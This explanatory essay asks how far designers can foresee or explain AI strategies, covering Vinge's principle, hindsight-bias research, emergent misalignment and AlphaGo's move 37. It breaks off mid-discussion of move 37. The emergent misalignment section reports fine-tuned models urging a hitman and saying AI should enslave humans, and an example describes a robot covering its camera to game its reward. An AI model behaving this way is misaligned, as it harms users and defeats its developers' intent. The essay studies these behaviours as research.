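# How far AI designers can foresee and explain novel machine strategies

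## What it means to foresee or explain a machine's strategy

AI designers usually set a goal and a method of pursuing it, and leave the system to work out the steps. The designers of a chess program, for example, supply the rules and the condition for winning, and the program picks the moves. Much of AI's value comes from this arrangement, since a program that could only repeat moves its designers knew would never play better than they do. But the designers may not know beforehand what their system will do, and may be unable to explain afterwards why it worked. Since programs first learned to play checkers in the 1950s, researchers have argued about how large these two gaps in knowledge are and whether they have to be so large.

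People can foresee what a machine will do at three levels of detail. The least specific is the outcome, for example that the program will win. The next is the kind of strategy, for example that it will trade pieces whenever it is ahead. The most specific is the instance, meaning the exact move, bet or line of proof. A spectator who barely knows the rules of chess can predict the outcome correctly but not the strategy or the moves, and a good coach may predict the kind of strategy without being able to predict any exact move.

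For most practical purposes, people need to foresee only the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for anticipating indicators such as success and safety. It holds that predicting a system's full behaviour is often impractical and sometimes beside the point, because people want AI to produce outputs they cannot produce themselves. Some outcomes are easier to predict than others. The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all score 62.5% overall, so the average cannot distinguish them. One fails mostly on winding roads and another mostly in fog, so a simple curve can predict how each will do on a given trip. Two others fail in no pattern that a simple formula would capture.

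Explaining a strategy after the event is different from foreseeing it. A trace explanation describes which computations led the system to its choice, for example that the program examined a certain number of positions and this move had the highest estimate. A domain explanation says why the strategy works in the terms of the game or the science, such as that the move takes away the knight's last safe square. Either can exist without the other. An engineer with a complete log of the calculations may still have no idea why the move is good, and a grandmaster may explain the move's merits very well in a way that has nothing to do with how the program found it. Language models add a further difficulty because they can imitate the explanation a person would give without reporting the actual cause, a problem that *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also notes.

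Explanations that sound right are easy to produce, so we need ways to catch the wrong ones. One way is to use the explanation to predict what the machine will do. If a program gives the safety of its king more weight than extra pieces, someone who knows this should be able to predict its choices in positions it has not yet been given. Another is to intervene, by altering the part of the system that the explanation identifies and checking that the behaviour changes to match. (Much of interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents and computes, works this way.) A third is to teach the strategy to a person and see whether that person plays better. These tests measure different things. Intervention tests the trace, and teaching tests the domain explanation. A student who improves has shown that the idea is sound, but not that the machine used it. Prediction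 tests both, but more weakly, because two different accounts can agree on every case tried so far and differ on the next one.

### Where the strategies come from

Most of a modern game-playing program's strategy is in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets these weights, and nobody writes the strategy down. In reinforcement learning, the training works by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The system acts and receives a reward, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

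A program for chess or Go typically has two such functions, sometimes in a single network. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible move, and a value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. The program then searches ahead from the current position, following possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It evaluates the positions it reaches with the value network and uses the policy network's probabilities to focus on promising branches. The designers may know every line of this code without knowing which move the program will choose.

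Much simpler programs had already raised the problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described learning machines that scored moves by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time, such a machine stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best fitted the won games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener reported that its opponents found originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy. He could also explain its main weakness from its design. It was clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same policy throughout the game.

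Wiener warned that learning machines may develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". He allowed that people can perhaps comprehend any machine they make "sooner or later", but he worried that understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. For example, a bottle factory run for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

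Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal that September. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces under *Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified". The two men were partly addressing different questions. A checkers program does get its aim from its programmer, but everything it does can follow from what the programmer put in without the programmer being able to see that it follows, much as a person can understand a set of axioms without seeing which theorems follow from them. On the narrower question of foresight, the checkers program was evidence for Wiener.

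### Vinge's principle

The best-known argument that such surprises are unavoidable began with a rejected short story. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius but cannot supply the thoughts that only a genius would have.

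Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that an agent cannot predict everything a more capable agent will do. Suppose a person plays chess worse than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov. If she could predict exactly what it would play in every position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as it does. But by assumption she plays worse, so she cannot predict all its moves. A programmer who sets out to build a player better than any human therefore gives up the ability to predict all its moves.

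The argument holds only if the game is too complicated for perfect play, the predictor works without machine help, and the predictions must be exact in every position.

Anyone with a copy of the program can find out its move by running it. A commenter on the Arbital article points out that one could even do Deep Blue's calculations by hand, given an absurd amount of time. This is prediction only in a thin sense, since the predictor learns the move by carrying out the computation that produces it. It is still useful because designers can run a system on a million test positions before they release it, though they will not have foreseen its behaviour in the positions they did not think to try.

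A person can also predict most of the program's moves and still be the weaker player, because the one move in ten they get wrong can decide the game. The argument doesn't rule out predicting what kind of move the program will make. Someone who could never match the program may know quite well that it will castle early and take space in the centre.

A club player can be nearly certain who will win a chess game while having almost no idea of the sequence of moves that will lead to the result. If the player guesses a strong program's move correctly 60% of the time, and the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is 0.6⁴⁰, or about 1 in 750 million. The result is much easier to predict when one side is far stronger. Chess's Elo rating system gives the stronger side an expected score of 1/(1+10^(−d/400)), where d is the gap in rating points and a draw counts as half a point.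 The expected score is 0.91 at a gap of 400 points and 0.99 at 800.

The flat 60% is a simplification, since some moves are more obvious than others. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a game from the 2006 world championship match in which 29 of Vladimir Kramnik's last 32 moves matched those of the program Fritz 9. But even at 90% a move, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is only about 1.5%.

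A person can be confident that a more capable agent will reach its goal without being able to predict its exact actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its title from this state of mind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To make that prediction, he needs both to know where the friend wants to go and to trust the friend's ability to get there.

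It should seem odd that anyone can know more about the result of a chess game than about its moves, because the moves determine the result. Arbital's explanation uses an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Someone writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make (5% each if there are 20 legal moves and no reason to favor any of them), and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The person then has identical expectations about the two players' next moves, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, since RandomBlue will soon blunder. An unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake, whereas an unexpected move by Deep Blue probably means that it found something the observer missed. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with a current program, Stockfish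 17. No human can see all the consequences of the rules of chess, so a strong player's surprising move gives the observer information about them.

Some readers found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One commented on his *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that an opponent who moves at random is just as unpredictable and will just as predictably lose. Another, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with the thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on. They are right that a predictable outcome with unpredictable steps is not special to intelligence, but predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to win. A third commenter noted that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out that a pinball will end in the hole; but the odds an amateur would give each of Kasparov's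 moves are not enough to work out that he will win.

### Strategies that people cannot hold in mind

Vinge's principle concerns agents that are better than the observer. Cognitive uncontainability is a broader notion, and in its weak form means only that people cannot hold all of an agent's possible strategies in mind. Chess is uncontainable in this sense, but tic-tac-toe is containable, because a person can learn its complete theory in an afternoon and then draw against even a perfect machine. Containability also depends on what the machine can do outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the joking example of a tic-tac-toe machine that could turn its transistors into a radio and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent, an option that the theory of tic-tac-toe leaves out.

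In the strong form, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if someone showed it to them beforehand. Arbital's example is an 11th-century observer who wants a cooler house. Running river water over nearby surfaces would make sense to this person, but even a clever observer could not tell from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because the reasons depend on facts about gases and electricity that nobody yet knew.

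In that example, the observer sees only a sketch of the air conditioner, with no working machine and no explanation. If the machine were switched on, the observer would feel cold air, and after a few months of physics lessons might well understand why. Strong uncontainability therefore means that people can't recognize the strategy in advance. There might also be strategies that people couldn't grasp even after patient teaching, but the air conditioner gives no reason to think so.

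A system can surprise people without being smarter than they are. It may search options that people seldom consider, and so find strange strategies while being worse than a human overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be understood this way. If so, a surprising strategy is by itself rather poor evidence of superior ability.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

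In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's principle into a formal-looking impossibility result. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

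Yampolskiy's argument seems right if it is taken to mean that a person cannot predict every decision exactly and unaided. The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions, or at least the ones that make the system superior. A person can still predict that a superintelligence will add two and two correctly. The argument also assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions as the system must be as smart as it is, which is not true of someone who gets the decisions by running a copy. Yampolskiy grants that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and treats whether people can explain such a system as a related but separate question.

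He also collects views on what stays predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought economic rationality would make the behaviour of competing agents partly predictable. Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Predictability depends heavily on how well people know the domain. They understand chemistry well enough to expect that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents, but unforeseen ways to exploit human psychology keep emerging.

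The most concrete item on his list comes from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that update by simple local rules. For some of these automata, the only way to learn the detailed behaviour is to run them, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict a coarser description of it. Of the work in the review, this comes closest to showing that we can foresee the kind of thing a system will do even when we can't foresee exactly what it will do. Machine strategies, however, may not become predictable when described more coarsely.

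Yampolskiy's proof of unpredictability does not support his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. A programmer can guarantee that a chess program never makes an illegal move, without predicting any of its moves, by having it choose from a list of legal ones. Guarantees of this sort cover all of a system's actions at once, but they are much harder to get for a system that acts in the open world, because nobody has a list of the safe actions.

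Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory in 2021 to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which is provably unsolvable. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden objected in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, that a similar argument would seem to apply to all programs. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the objection in an essay written for a contest on views about AI. Engineers build reliable calculators, they note, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like one.

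Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then try a better argument. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain how its own deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether the system would behave safely, the system could apply it to itself and know the result early. They conclude that no such procedure exists. They admit that the argument's weak point is its reliance on certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, such as whether they will eat ice cream tonight, so the first premise is false when restated in terms of probability. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fall back on the practical objection that nobody has a method for making such predictions with a provable margin of error.

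### Whether knowing the goal is enough

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that knowing a system's goal already requires prediction. They are responding to the view that designers who know the goal do not need to predict actions. On this view, designers would not need to predict the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, if they could safely say that the move would bring the program closer to winning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three accounts of what a system's goal, or utility function, might be.

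If the goal is a summary of what the system tends to do, claiming to know the goal amounts to claiming to know the behaviour, so the reply is circular. If the system picked up the goal in training, designers cannot determine it directly. A robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it will paint floors red once someone gives it paint. If the goal is hard-wired, knowing it would solve the problem, but it is doubtful that the systems most likely to lead to general intelligence will have such goals.

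This seems hasty for games but about right elsewhere. The designers of a chess program write the winning condition into the reward or the search, and they have good reason to trust its competence after a long record of wins. They therefore meet both of Yudkowsky's requirements without foreseeing any moves. Outside such closed settings, the evidence about a system's goals is mostly its past behaviour, so the designers' foresight depends on how far that behaviour determines what the system will do next.

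Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind work this out mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), under assumptions that favour the observers. They assume that observers can see the quantity the system is maximising, that the system always picks the best option according to its internal model of the world, and that this model is exactly right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 gives a good result for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Doctors now want to use the system on patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at a fixed level.

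Two different models of the disease fit the training data perfectly. For the new patients, one model predicts that treatment 1 will succeed 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%, while the other predicts 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. Observers know the AI's goal and that it pursues it optimally, but they cannot predict which treatment it will choose because they cannot tell which model it has learned.

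Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when observers can rule out at least one of its decisions in a new setting, and strongly predictable when they can rule out all but one. The medical AI is neither. From the data, observers can tell only that the advantage it assigns to treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and +0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it could choose either treatment. Watching the system in several environments narrows the range. If observers know that something about the setting has changed but not what, they can't rule out any decision.

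The range widens if the AI has learned a stand-in for the intended goal. Suppose it maximises its own measure of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when the doctors' measure is good. The range then runs from −0.64 to +0.82. If there is no known link between the two measures, it covers the whole scale. These limits apply to observers who can see only the AI's behaviour. Someone who could read the AI's model of the disease directly would know which treatment it was going to pick.

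## Hindsight bias and forecasts recorded in advance

Designers may not have predicted what a system would do, even if they could have. Unless they wrote down their expectations beforehand, the evidence comes from papers they wrote and interviews they gave after they knew the result. This evidence is hard to trust because of what psychologists call hindsight bias: people who know how something turned out tend to judge it more foreseeable or inevitable than it looked beforehand.

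### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in an experiment whose design Yudkowsky describes in *Hindsight bias* (2007). Participants read about an unfamiliar event, such as the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the account. The experimenters also told four other groups how the conflict had supposedly ended, giving each group a different outcome. Each of these four groups thought the outcome it had heard was substantially more likely than the other groups did.

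At most one of the four endings was true, so the participants can't all have been noticing that the account pointed to the real one. But they might still have been reasoning sensibly, because someone who hears that the Gurkhas won learns something about how strong they were and should raise the probability of a Gurkha victory. Fischhoff addressed this objection in his next two experiments, which Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) summarise in *Hindsight Bias*. He told participants to ignore the outcome and answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave it too high a probability. The same thing happened when he asked them to answer as other people would who did not know the outcome.

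Participants were mostly unaware of the effect. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the account seemed relevant to them. A chess commentator can easily make the same mistake. After a program wins with a strange sacrifice, the weak pawns around the losing king look like an obvious clue, but many other features of the position would have looked just as telling after a different result.

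In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied hindsight bias about scientific results. All participants read how several experiments worked. Some also learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. If AI researchers are like these participants, they will underrate how much a new experiment has taught them and be too confident that its result will replicate.

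### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Hindsight can distort how people remember an earlier forecast, how inevitable the outcome seems to them, and how foreseeable they think it was. Researchers often study these three errors together, but they are distinct.

Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the outcomes, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People remembered their predictions as closer to what happened than they had been. Similarly, people who learn that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high remember their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they were.

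An outcome can seem inevitable without seeming foreseeable, because inevitability depends on how the world works and foreseeability depends on what people knew. Fischhoff's term "creeping determinism" covered both. Blank and Nestler reported in 2006 that people saw the result of Leipzig's bid for the Olympics as both inevitable and unforeseeable. An engineer whose cleaning robot earned its reward by covering its own camera could easily conclude that the reward rule made the trick certain, and still insist that nobody could have guessed it.

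A dated note would show what the engineer had predicted. To find out whether the trick was foreseeable, she could describe the robot to people who have not heard the story and ask what they think it will do. Inevitability is easier to study in AI than in history, because researchers can run the training again. If a strategy appears in only two training runs out of ten, it was not inevitable, however natural it looks afterwards. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) about experiments on whether language models can describe their own habits. He said that repeating an experiment with the same data in a different order sometimes gave significantly different results.

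### How well the findings replicate

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the 1975 experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants, and found an effect of d = 0.60. Here d is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.60 means that a random person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a success. The same team also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's study with 608 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that as a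 success too.

The Brazilian replication, by contrast, found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people after preregistering it, which means publicly fixing their plan before collecting data. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave d = 0.12, which by the same arithmetic is about 53% against 50%. The printed margin of error runs from 0.07 to 0.37, which is lopsided around 0.12, so one of the figures may be a misprint. FORRT also lists a failed replication by Pinto (2024). That study also looked at symptoms of depression, and its reported finding has almost the same wording as Seda's, so FORRT may be counting one study twice.

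Munnich and colleagues also found little hindsight bias in two preregistered experiments with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, on topics such as whether early exposure to television delays language. In the first experiment, people who did not know the results reported more surprise on average for all four studies, but the difference was statistically reliable for only one. The second experiment found no statistically reliable difference for any study. Two features of the design weaken this evidence against the bias. The first experiment had only about 37 people in each of its three groups, too few to detect an effect of d = 0.40 reliably. Everyone also had to explain how each study could have come out differently before rating it, which Munnich and colleagues suspect may have removed the bias.

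The disagreement seems to be more about the size of the bias than about whether it exists. By 2007, according to Blank and colleagues, more than 150 articles and chapters had addressed it, in settings including medical diagnosis, courtrooms and politics. Published studies may exaggerate an effect, since null results are harder to publish, but Chen's replications were large. The replications also don't count against distorted memory, because neither Chen's nor the Brazilian one asked people to recall an earlier forecast. The Brazilian result does rule out a standard correction for the bias. If a researcher recalls having given a result a 30% chance, nobody can work out from this literature whether the true figure was 28% or 10%.

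### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias hardly reduces it. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), which Yudkowsky recounts, participants judged whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, where a blockage could cause a flood. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the participants who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought it did not need to take precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Of those who learned of the flood and were explicitly warned about hindsight bias, 56% did.

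A court might have to decide a very similar question about a company whose AI system had caused harm, and the judge would already know about the harm. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), lists legal judgements and safety engineering among the practical areas where others have said hindsight bias plays a part. He concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might reduce it.

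One way to reduce hindsight bias is to make people imagine the opposite result. When Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have gone the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear. The exercise can also backfire if it asks for too much. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Sanna and colleagues that again used the British–Gurkha war. People who had to give two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, but people who had to give ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of so many.

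Explanations can make hindsight bias worse. In a 1995 study by Wong, people read either the real result or its opposite for each of 12 studies of teaching methods, sometimes with an explanation. The explanations made the results seem more obvious. The public often learns about a new AI strategy and why it works at the same time, which makes it hard for people to judge whether they would have thought of it.

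Yudkowsky advises writing predictions down in advance. He argues that a model of the world should be judged by how much probability it assigned to what happened, and that hindsight distorts this judgment. Suppose a researcher gave a result a 5% chance but later remembers giving it 25%. She will think her theory made the result five times as likely as it did, and will see less reason to change the theory. A written forecast protects against this error even if she is as biased as everyone else, because she can look it up.

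### Why testimony can err in either direction

Hindsight bias should make AI strategies sound more obvious than they were, but people who retell them also have a reason to make them sound less obvious, because surprises make better stories. Collections of anecdotes about AI systems that astonished their makers will leave out the much larger number of runs in which the system did what everyone expected. Each retelling can also omit that a colleague said at the time that something like this might happen.

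A witness's self-interest matters too. A designer whose program found a brilliant move may like to say that the approach was always going to produce such moves, but would be safer saying that nobody could have known if the program had deleted a customer's files. Blank and colleagues cite studies of financial decisions in which the size of the bias seemed to depend on whether the outcome was favourable and on people's wish to protect themselves.

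It would therefore be a mistake to correct all testimony in the same direction, because a critic who calls a result obvious and a discoverer who calls it astonishing could both be sincerely mistaken.

### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 discovery about language models is a good test of these difficulties because the researchers tried to collect other people's expectations before they published. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the already trained model some additional training on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users did not ask for insecure code, and the responses did not mention the flaw.

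The researchers expected the model to learn only this narrow habit. It learned the habit, writing insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tests, but it also began to give alarming answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. When a user wrote that she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. Another answer was that AI should enslave humans. According to Evans, who supervised the work, the model often chose Hitler, Stalin or a list of Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. At other times it chose Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers or users want.

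The team found this by accident. Evans told AXRP that they were studying whether models can describe behaviour they picked up in training, and tried insecure code as one more example. When they asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, it gave a much lower score than the original model had given itself. Jan Betley wondered whether the score was accurate. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that he told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they tried more innocent questions, it gave the disturbing answers.

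Evans was sceptical at first, because the narrow training might have damaged the model and made it give random answers, some of them nasty. The team therefore trained comparison models. One learned from nearly identical requests with secure code and showed almost no misalignment. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example for a computer security class. This model also showed little of the bad behaviour, so insecure code alone could not explain it.

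### Whether anyone saw it coming

In the supplementary notes to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the team states that, to the best of its knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour. In 2026, Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that implied it. Both statements come from people who already knew the result and stood to benefit from its being new.

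The survey is better evidence because respondents answered before they knew the result. Evans calls it "a little survey" in which the team asked people whether they could predict the result, without revealing that it already had a surprising one. If the team had revealed this, respondents could have guessed from that hint alone that the model did something strange. Evans says that people did not expect the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post on follow-up experiments by another team, describes the respondents as experts and the result as highly unexpected to them.

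These accounts give the verdict in words, without the number of respondents, the wording of the questions or the spread of the answers, so it is impossible to say how surprised people were. If only one expert in fifty thought the effect likely, it was close to unforeseeable with the knowledge of the time. But if one in five did, some people in the field could have predicted it, and it is more useful to ask why nobody ran the experiment earlier.

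*Nature*'s referees disagreed about whether the article's findings were surprising, as the journal's published *Peer Review File* shows. One found it "very surprising" that training a model on insecure code led it to express hatred of humanity. Another initially called the observations original, but in the second round wrote that it "isn't surprising" that narrow training can undo a model's refusals in all areas. Earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so training that disturbs this direction in one area should weaken refusals in others. The referee added that the paper's scientific value seemed to depend entirely on the result being surprising.

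The referee's first argument could be hindsight bias, but it is fairer to check it as a claim about what earlier knowledge implied. The refusal theory predicts a model that will help with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues replied that their model still refused most such requests, as it had with the napalm recipe, but volunteered harmful answers to harmless questions. They had also trained a separate model to stop refusing, and it behaved differently from the first. Someone reasoning from the refusal research beforehand would probably have predicted the wrong behaviour. The referee also argued that the model infers a hidden aim from its training examples and carries it over to new situations. This fits the result better, though the team objected that the bad answers do not seem to serve any consistent aim.

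Others said that they had long expected training to generalise in strange and unwanted ways, and that emergent misalignment was an example. Of outcome, kind and instance, they claim to have foreseen the kind. This is plausible, since people worried about training that generalises badly long before this experiment. But so broad a forecast deserves only modest credit for this result, because "something strange and unwanted" would also have covered a model that flattered everyone or answered every question in Python.

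Researchers may also have seen a similar effect before it had a name. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) write that models fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions had shown toxic behaviour, which researchers "later termed" emergent misalignment. That earlier observation would make the effect more foreseeable in principle, but it isn't evidence that anyone used the trivia result to predict what fine-tuning on insecure code would do.

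### How large the effect was

The size of the effect to be predicted depends on the questions asked. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of preregistered questions, the rate was 5.7%. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, understood the eight to be questions where the bad behaviour was concentrated. Evans told him that the answers printed in the paper's figures were "somewhat selected for being amusing and maybe over the top", though the team posted many more online.

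One critic pointed out that a GPT-4o trained to stop refusing harmful requests scored 5.2% on the preregistered questions, hardly different from the insecure-code model's score. On those questions alone, the evidence for a distinctive new effect is thin. The team told the referees that it had used the preregistered questions to show that the effect was not confined to the original eight, and that the exact rate was not important because it varies with the model and the question. The insecure-code model also did worse than the comparison models on two standard tests, which measure truthfulness and ethical choices in text-based games. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate on the selected questions rose to about 50%.

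The reply is convincing on whether the effect exists, and a developer has a problem if a model urges even a few percent of users to harm themselves. But scoring a forecast depends on the exact rate, which varies with the questions, so someone has to specify which questions count first. A forecast that the insecure-code model would give misaligned answers more than 10% of the time would have been right about GPT-4o on the selected questions and wrong about the same model on the preregistered ones.

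Forecasters have to settle the grading method as well as the questions. The team had another model score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, discarded incoherent answers, and counted those scoring below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that the rate depends on the grader and the cut-off as well as on the questions, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways. Two forecasters could therefore predict the same rate while expecting very different misbehavior.

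### Testing the explanations by prediction

A good explanation of emergent misalignment should let researchers predict where it will appear next. Betley and colleagues proposed that the model generalizes the apparent intent behind its training examples. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting beginner is malicious, and Evans suggests that the model can adopt the character of a generally malicious assistant more easily than that of one who is malicious about Python and kind otherwise. He admits that this is not a full explanation.

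The idea fits the comparison model, whose users asked for insecure code, because writing the same code on request doesn't imply bad intent. It also suggests that harmful advice on other subjects should have a similar effect. Other teams confirmed this by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%.

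Harmless training data is more of a problem for the intent explanation. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, with no malicious content in either dataset. On the same eight questions, 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent responses were misaligned, respectively. An earlier team had found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. Either malicious intent is not necessary, or a rate of around 5% is too low to show that anything malicious has spread. The higher rates, such as 20% for GPT-4o, are harder to dismiss this way.

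An OpenAI team identified a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger during training on insecure code and then becomes active on unrelated questions. Other teams found that they could raise or lower misalignment by adding or subtracting such patterns. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect.

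The same study shows that an explanation can easily be wrong. At first, a handful of well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to the length of the responses in the training data. When they evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Anyone who had forecast from the first result that misalignment was easy to correct would have been relying largely on an effect of response length.

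*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises follow-up research for mostly presenting new cases as coincidental discoveries, without common principles to guide the search. It examines how similar the original model's internal activity is from one training example to another. If that similarity turns out to correlate with how far bad behaviour spreads, researchers could measure it before training and record a forecast.

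Knowing about the effect has not prevented surprises. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer even dangerous requests, to measure what their systems could do without safeguards. Evans said in 2026 that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models had turned out to be somewhat misaligned, with malicious tendencies that the company had not intended and that the people using them had not noticed. This would have been hard to predict from the original experiments, in which the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the way the insecure-code model did.

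## AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won 4–1, a result few people had foreseen. Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, recalls that many had expected programs to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with top professionals. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 the previous October, but Lee Sedol was a much stronger player. Hajin Lee, the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, had given the two sides equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Google, which owned AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, wrote afterwards that the result had surprised its team too.

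### Game 2 and the fifth line

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Players count lines inwards from the edge. Stones on the third line help secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line give up some of that security for more influence over the centre.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone and one line further from the edge. It presses the opponent down toward the edge, so the opponent usually gets solid territory along the side and the attacker gets strength facing the centre. Players regard this as a fair trade when the opponent's stone is on the third line. On move 37 of game 2, AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth. This offered Lee an extra row of territory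 in return for a gain in the centre that was hard to measure.

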